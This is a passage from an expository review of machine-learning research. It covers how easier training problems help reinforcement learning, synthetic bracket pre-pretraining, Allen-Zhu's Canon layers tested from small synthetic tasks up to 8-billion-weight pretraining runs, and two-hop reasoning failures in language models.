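Ran-Milo and colleagues analyze a highly simplified one-layer transformer. The model sees the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It may write intermediate points before it answers. They prove that if enough training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links one at a time, and can then do so for chains of any length. If all the examples start far from the end, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. This is because an untrained model that starts far away will almost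 certainly jump to an unrelated point along the way, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. The reward then contains almost no information about which steps were good.

They then tested the prediction on math problems. The synthetic model is the 100-million-weight network that Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained on generated problems with 2 to 10 operations. The natural-text models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, work on a shuffled list of equations modulo 2, with no story. The difficulty of this task is the number of links in the longest chain leading to the target. The table shows the percentage of the hardest problems that each model solved after reinforcement learning.

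| Training problems | Synthetic model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 43.2 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| Easier and hardest | 84.8 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Easier only | 78.7 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

In both settings, adding easier problems helped a lot, and even training without the hardest problems beat training on them alone. The benefit remained when Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with equal numbers of difficulty levels, so variety in difficulty doesn't explain it. Qwen scored 96.8% with the sets that included easier problems and 52.9% with the others, while the synthetic model scored 80.2% and 48.2%.

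The columns agree on the direction of the effect, but its size can't be compared between them because the models were scored differently. The synthetic model solves a problem if any of its 128 attempts gives the right answer. The natural-text models get one attempt, but every answer is 0 or 1, so guessing scores about 50%. Training only on the hardest problems therefore left them at the level of guessing, while the synthetic model's 43.2% can't be interpreted as simply.

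Ran-Milo and colleagues also looked at how Qwen solves the problems. They used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain, and had GPT-5.1 classify 100 of the trained model's correct solutions. In 98 of them, the model first traced the chain back from the target and then computed forward. The solutions used to train the synthetic iGSM models omit this backward reasoning. A natural-text model that writes it down may need less internal planning, which is a reason to doubt that the two kinds of model solve such problems the same way.

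The hardest problems in the main test, however, don't require planning. Each has 15 variables and a chain of 14 links, so every variable lies on the chain and only one order of calculation is possible. A model can ignore the question until the end and simply compute each variable once its inputs are known. In the Qwen solution that Ran-Milo and colleagues print, the model starts from the known value and works mostly forward. High accuracy on these problems is evidence that a model can calculate reliably step by step, but it doesn't show whether the model would leave out irrelevant quantities.

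*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports one experiment that trains GPT-2 from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers and another that fine-tunes Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K. In both, ordinary training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning beat ordinary training alone. Because the experiments differ in both task and pretraining, their agreement is stronger evidence that the result is general than if they had been similar. However, a disagreement would have been almost impossible to explain.

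### When a benefit transfers but its explanation doesn't

All these studies train a model on generated problems during or after its training on natural text. In pre-pretraining, a model instead trains briefly on artificial sequences first, other than math problems, and ordinary pretraining then starts from the resulting weights. A common choice is a language of interleaved brackets, in which every opening bracket has to be closed later.

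Earlier studies found that small models learn from natural text more efficiently if they are first trained on synthetic data. They attributed this to a grammatical prior: nested brackets in the synthetic data prepare the model for the nested structure of sentences. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested the benefit and the explanation separately in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*.

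Starting with 500 training steps on brackets usually also helped models that then trained on natural text. The experiments compared models with and without these steps, using three sizes (500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights) and four mixtures of natural text, code and math. In 9 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture, the brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points. Spending the same 500 steps on ordinary text had almost no effect, so the extra training alone can't account for the gains. In longer runs with 3 billion weights, the brackets still added 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens. With 7 billion weights, the gain averaged 0.6 points.

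The evidence that brackets improve benchmark scores was much stronger than the evidence that they do so by teaching grammar. If the brackets taught something about grammar, the models should have become better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its average over the later checkpoints is larger than its standard deviation. The gain in benchmark scores was stable in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the gain on the grammar test was stable in only one. Sequences without any grammar, produced by a simple rule that updates a grid of cells, worked about as well as brackets.

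They propose that the brackets instead train the model to retrieve specific items from far back in the text. In all 12 combinations, the bracket models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Another synthetic task, which only requires the model to track which symbols have already appeared, lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points on average.

This second explanation fits better but is also uncertain. In one of the long runs, the brackets raised the benchmark average by 1.6 points while retrieval got slightly worse. In another combination, ordinary text in the first 500 steps improved retrieval more than brackets did in any of the 12 combinations. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so some of these exceptions may be noise. But nobody has yet changed only a model's retrieval ability to test whether its benchmark scores change too.

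The recipe in Part 2.2 needs the same two tests. If adding retry data to a natural-text model's pretraining raised its math accuracy, that would confirm the benefit, but the model might be making fewer mistakes rather than correcting them. In that case the recipe would still be worth using, but there would be no reason to expect the model to recover better from the mistakes it still makes.

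## Testing predictions from small synthetic models in large pretraining runs

Researchers can test predictions from synthetic experiments by pretraining large models on natural text. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a co-author of Parts 2.1 and 2.2, has done this for model architectures. In Part 4.1, he ranked architectures by how well small networks learned synthetic tasks. In Part 4.2, dated December 2025, he compared the same families of architectures in 64 pretraining runs on natural text, using about 1.2 million GPU-hours.

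### Five tasks for ranking designs

Academic groups often compare architectures by pretraining 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu found that changing only the random seed at this scale moves many benchmark scores by 1 to 4 percentage points, as much as the scores of most architectures differ. He therefore built five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one skill.

| Task | What the network has to do |
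|---|---|
| Depo | Follow up to 8 or 16 links through a shuffled list of pairs |
| Brevo | List everything that one item in a dependency graph depends on, in a workable order |
| Capo | Store facts from invented biographies, each seen 100 times |
| Mano | Evaluate an arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing any steps |
| Lano | Produce sequences that obey a complicated artificial grammar |

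The networks have 8 or 12 layers and fewer than 100 million weights, except for the Capo networks, which vary more in size. Every design gets the same training budget, so a higher score means that a design learns faster. The other designs might still learn the task with more training.

Brevo is a version of iGSM that keeps the dependency graph but drops the words and numbers. For the marsh problem, a network would read the arrows and then list the five necessary quantities, each after the ones it depends on. Allen-Zhu writes that a network must work out the whole order before it writes the first item. This doesn't follow, for the same reason that minimal traces don't prove an early plan. Probes could show whether the network plans the order early, but Part 4.1 doesn't include probing.

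The other tasks are further from iGSM. Depo and Mano require an answer with no written steps, while the standard iGSM models write out every step. Allen-Zhu also avoids testing on problems longer than those in training because he considers the results too sensitive to random seeds. Such tests are the main evidence in Part 2.1. None of the five tasks involves making or correcting a mistake, so even if every prediction were correct, that would not support the findings about error detection and retry data.

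### What a Canon layer does

Suppose a text mentions "Betty Crane" and later "Betty" again, and the model has to predict "Crane". Attention can find the first "Betty", but the state there contains nothing about the next word, because the model reads from left to right. One layer therefore has to copy "Betty" into the state at "Crane". A later layer can then search for "Betty" and find "Crane". Using attention, which can search the whole text, to move information by one token is wasteful, and a Canon layer does it directly:

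h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers at token *t*, and ⊙ multiplies each number in the list by its own learned weight. If one of these numbers is 5 at the current token and 2, 0 and 1 at the three tokens before it, and the weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the result is 5 + (0.1 × 5) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) = 6.8. Allen-Zhu inserts Canon layers at up to four points in each Transformer layer: before the attention part, inside it, before the feed-forward part and inside the feed-forward part. Together they increase the number of weights in a small network by less than 0.5%.

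Canon layers had a large effect on the synthetic tasks. On one version of Depo, a standard network's accuracy was near zero at four links, while the same network with Canon layers exceeded 50% at eight. Saving one attention layer can't explain such a gain, and adding Canon layers to only the first block produced little of it. Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to Canon layers helping a network build long chains out of shorter ones it has already learned. He adds that a standard network could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

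That explanation matters for the claim about depth. The table shows the percentage of Brevo problems solved by a wider network and by a deeper one with about a third fewer weights.

| Network | 70 items | 70 items, with Canon | 110 items | 110 items, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 512 | 89 | 90 | 40 | 54 |
| 8 layers, width 768 | 64 | 88 | 10 | 45 |

Without Canon layers, the deeper network does much better than the shallower one, as on iGSM. With them, its lead shrinks from 25 points to 2 on the smaller graphs and from 30 to 9 on the larger ones. So the shallower network may trail partly because it learns slowly, which a lightweight component can largely fix. Each figure is the best of four runs with different learning rates, so differences of a few points could be noise, but the lead shrinks by too much for noise to explain. Adding Canon layers to the shallow iGSM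 networks would show how much of their deficit remains.

### Canon layers at 1.3 to 8 billion weights

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu pretrained models on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Training one model with 8 billion weights cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen of the runs compare a standard Llama-type Transformer with a version that has Canon layers, each trained at two learning rates. For each model, the table shows the better of the two results, first as an average over 13 benchmarks and then on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

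| Weights, tokens | Average, standard | Average, Canon | MMLU, standard | MMLU, Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |

Allen-Zhu didn't repeat any run with a new seed, but training at two learning rates partly serves the same purpose. The Canon version had a higher 13-benchmark average than the standard model in all eight comparisons at the same learning rate. If the two designs were equally good, this would happen about once in 256 tries. The standard model also seems to have been a fair baseline, since it scored 2.5 points higher than a comparable model that Nvidia had trained on the same data.

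Allen-Zhu measured the saving in training tokens by finding when the Canon model first reached the standard model's final MMLU score. The saving is the share of training tokens remaining at that point. At 8 billion weights it is 27.7%, which he rounds to 30%. MMLU scores jump by two or three points between checkpoints, so a chance jump could make the saving look larger than it is. Smoothing the curve barely changes the estimate at 8 billion weights, which stays between 25.5% and 28.1%, but the estimates for the smallest model are much less stable. Canon layers also slow each training step, so the original code saved only about 20% of training time. Newer code has removed most of the slowdown.

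Canon layers improved results in both the synthetic tasks and the large runs, but the size of the improvement didn't transfer. On the synthetic task Depo, they let a network follow two to four times as many links. In the large runs, they added one to three points on an exam that mostly tests knowledge.

### The near-tie between two linear designs

The other 48 runs test linear models, which replace attention's access to every earlier token with a fixed-size memory. At each token, gated linear attention (GLA) fades the old memory a little and adds new information. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) reads what the memory already holds and writes only the correction. Allen-Zhu improved both designs and gave them the same memory size and number of weights. The table again reports the benchmark average.

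| Weights | GLA | GDN | GLA with Canon | GDN with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

On the synthetic tasks, the simpler GLA caught up with GDN once both had Canon layers, and it does so here too. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's extra mechanisms may mostly do what Canon layers do, which is to mix neighboring tokens. At 8 billion weights, however, GDN led by only 0.4 points without Canon layers, so there was little gap to close. The training-loss curves are better evidence, because they nearly coincide at every size. But GDN still leads on MMLU, by 1.0 point at 8 billion weights and 1.3 points at 3 billion.

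### Which predictions came first

Part 4.2 closes with a list of synthetic findings and what became of each. This is a shortened version.

| Finding on synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion weights, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Yes |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Yes, according to Allen-Zhu |
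| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Yes |
| Linear models retrieve poorly from their input | Yes, less convincingly | Yes |
| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly than Transformers | All models fail | Nearly all models fail |

The results for the second row are more mixed than the list suggests. At 3 billion weights, Canon layers raised the benchmark average of Mamba2, another linear design, by 1.2 points and GDN's by only 0.5, although the training losses follow the predicted order. Allen-Zhu had also written in Part 4.1 that adding Canon layers never hurts. That claim, which isn't on the list, failed at 1.3 billion weights, where Canon layers lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1. He calls this "a genuine regression" because the model stayed behind throughout the second half of training.

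A synthetic result counts as a prediction only if it came before the large run. The gain for Transformers qualifies on the public record, since the first version of Part 4.1 appeared in May 2025 and Allen-Zhu released the large Transformers that July. The near-tie between GLA and GDN qualifies less clearly, because he added the synthetic GDN results only after a conference had accepted Part 4.1, and the text that contains them already cites the large runs. He says he did the small experiments first, and he may well have, but the publication dates can't confirm it.

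The prediction about retrieval was clearly right. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, then asked for one of the years. Transformers got at least 99.5% right at every size, while the linear models ranged from about 72% to 98%. When the unrelated text grew to 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion weights fell to 68.2%, while both Transformers of that size stayed above 97%. But this was a safe prediction, because earlier work had already proved that models with a fixed-size memory, like the linear ones, are limited in copying and had found them weak at looking up entries in a phone book.

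Some results first appear in Part 4.2 and were not predictions, including the size of the token saving and the failure on two-hop questions at 8 billion weights. A more efficient output gate for the linear models also belongs in this group, because Allen-Zhu says he first found it on the synthetic tasks but has published neither those runs nor the natural-text comparison that followed.

### What could have counted against Canon layers

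Before the large runs, Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of natural text. The gain for standard Transformers was smaller than the differences between random seeds. He took this as a sign that the experiment was too insensitive, and he now argues that pretraining on natural text can be a worse test of an architecture than a small synthetic task.

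The statistical part of this argument is sound. Suppose a model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and one design is truly one point better than another. The difference between one run of each design has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a single comparison will often favor the worse design. Researchers would need about eight runs of each design for a one-point gain to equal two standard errors. Synthetic runs are easy to repeat because each takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 7,000 to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

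However, a sensitive synthetic task may not be relevant to natural text, because it may reveal a large difference that has no effect there. We would then expect a null result on natural text. If the trillion-token runs had also shown no gain, Allen-Zhu could have called them too small as well. The prediction would be impossible to refute if every null result were explained by insufficient scale.

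He concludes that only the sensitivity of the experiment changed, since the architecture is the same in both studies. The result supports his reading, but the benefit itself could also have grown, because the later runs used at least ten times as many tokens and better data. He acknowledges that he can't separate these two factors. The training curves are public, so anyone can check how large the gap was after the first 100 billion tokens.

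It would have counted against the prediction if the Canon models had been consistently worse, as Mamba2 was on MMLU at the smallest size, or if enough repeated runs had shown that any gain was too small to matter. In future tests, researchers should choose the model size, the benchmarks and the smallest gain that would matter before they start.

The Transformers with Canon layers also differ from the standard ones in their position encoding, which gives attention information about how far apart tokens are. The standard models apply rotary position encoding to every dimension of each attention head, while the Canon models apply it to only a quarter of them because that worked better on the synthetic tasks. No large run separates the two changes, so part of the gain might come from the position encoding. The linear models avoid this problem because they have no explicit position encoding. One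 of them, GLA, gained from Canon layers at every size, though the gain shrank from 2.8 points to 1.2 and then 0.4 as the models grew.

Allen-Zhu invented the synthetic tasks, promoted the component that did well on them and ran the test. His multiple roles are less of a concern for the main result because the 13 benchmarks are standard ones that he didn't design. The recipes, code and results for all 64 runs are public, as are the weights of the 16 Transformers. The linear models' weights are not public, so checking those models requires retraining them.

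Two much larger open models, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab (975 billion weights) and Marin (535 billion), have since included similar layers. It's a good sign that other developers judged such layers worth including. But both models place them differently from Canon layers, and short convolutions of this kind are older than Canon layers, so the developers may have got the idea elsewhere. Adoption also doesn't measure how much the layers help, as a controlled comparison would.

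### The two-hop test

The result most relevant to planning comes from a two-step question. The input lists three people's birth years, for example Ana 1987, Ben 1962 and Cleo 2004. It then says that Dev was born in the same year as Cleo, Eve in the same year as Ana, and Finn in the same year as Ben. The model has to complete a sentence giving Dev's birth year. The real test uses random full names, and the whole input is only about 100 tokens long. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

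With no background text, all configurations except the Transformers with 8 billion weights scored within five points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing. Those Transformers, with and without Canon layers, reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of Wikipedia text. Changing the wording, or asking about cities and colleges instead of years, made little difference. Models that combined attention and linear layers weren't reliable at the task either.

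A model could score 50% by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest, since 25% plus a third of 75% is 50%. It could also score 50% without following the link, by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. With 1,000 questions per condition, a score of 50% is well above chance.

The test measures what a model can do internally, without writing out steps. The prompt stops where the year belongs, the model may write at most 10 tokens, and it sees no worked examples. The same models correctly answered at least 99% of the one-step questions when there was no background text, so many of them might find 2004 if they could first write that Dev was born in the same year as Cleo. Allen-Zhu reports no such condition, but anyone can test it on the public Transformers.

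A network with 124 million weights trained only on iGSM looks far more capable than a model more than 60 times as large trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Probes could recover even indirect dependencies from such a small network's state, and Puduppully and colleagues' no-trace model solved most seven-operation problems. The larger model mostly failed to follow one link. Network size therefore can't be the obstacle, and the likely cause is that web text contains too few examples of this task.

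This counts against assuming that natural-text models plan the way the iGSM models seem to. To identify every necessary quantity before the first step, a model must follow many links internally, and natural-text models struggle to follow a single link. But the test is indirect, because it uses arbitrary links between random names, while in ordinary word problems the meaning often helps the model. A model's state can also contain information that its answer doesn't use, as V-probing of Qwen2.5-7B suggested.

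### Two-hop tests of other open models

An independent test suggests that some open models trained on a broader mixture than Nemotron-CC, which is mostly web text, have the same problem. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B pairs of facts such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C". The models could name A's grandchild when the prompt contained one such family, but when it contained two, they guessed between the two grandchildren.

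Success with a single family shows little, because the prompt contains only one person who could be the grandchild. The version with a second family is closer to Allen-Zhu's test, and the models failed it in the same way. These are all base models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so we can't infer much from either study about the much larger reasoning models now in use.

Guo and colleagues also trained a three-layer Transformer on a symbolic version with five chains at once. For the first 400 or so training steps, the network learned only to guess among the five possible endpoints. After about 800 steps, its accuracy suddenly rose to almost 100%. In the trained network, the first layer copies each item into the state of the item that follows it, the second finds the middle of the right chain, and the third finds the end.

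The first of these operations is the kind of local copying that a Canon layer provides. The network also used one layer for each link after the first, although theorists had described a method that needs fewer layers. This result fits Ye and colleagues' idea that models trace dependencies layer by layer, at least in networks trained on a single task.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) covers a related skill, combining two facts learned in training rather than read in the prompt. Without writing any steps, models could do this better than chance if both facts had appeared in the same training document, even with facts about three unrelated groups of entities in between, but they failed if the facts came from separate documents. So models trained on natural text can sometimes take two steps internally, but changing how the facts are presented in training can remove this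 ability.

### The advice to add reasoning data early

Allen-Zhu concludes from the two-hop failure that developers should mix examples of reasoning over a given text into pretraining early, with simple two-hop questions appearing well before the first trillion tokens. Otherwise, he argues, later training has to reshape a model that has already absorbed most of its knowledge.

This is a recipe claim, and none of the 64 runs tests it. Each run uses the same kind of data throughout, so the runs show only that models lack a skill when their data rarely requires it. His argument about timing rests on earlier parts of the series, including the finding that light fine-tuning failed to teach error correction on iGSM. The experiment with OLMo-2-1B-Exp showed that a small amount of iGSM data in pretraining can teach part of a skill, but it didn't compare adding the data early with adding it late.

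Guo and colleagues, however, report that very few steps of fine-tuning were enough for an existing large model to adopt a correct method and stop guessing. So this skill seems to need little training when it is added late. Allen-Zhu could reply that a model fine-tuned on one narrow format has learned less than a model that practiced the skill throughout pretraining. He already accepts that the skill can be added late, though he says this takes a lot of training.

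A direct comparison would take much less compute than the original 64 runs. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same text and give both the same set of two-hop examples, spread over the first half of training for one model and the second half for the other. A third model would get the examples only in fine-tuning. They would then test all three models on wordings and kinds of fact absent from the examples, and on ordinary word problems that need several steps. If Allen-Zhu is right, the model that saw the examples early should do best on the unfamiliar problems, even if all three do equally well on the familiar format.
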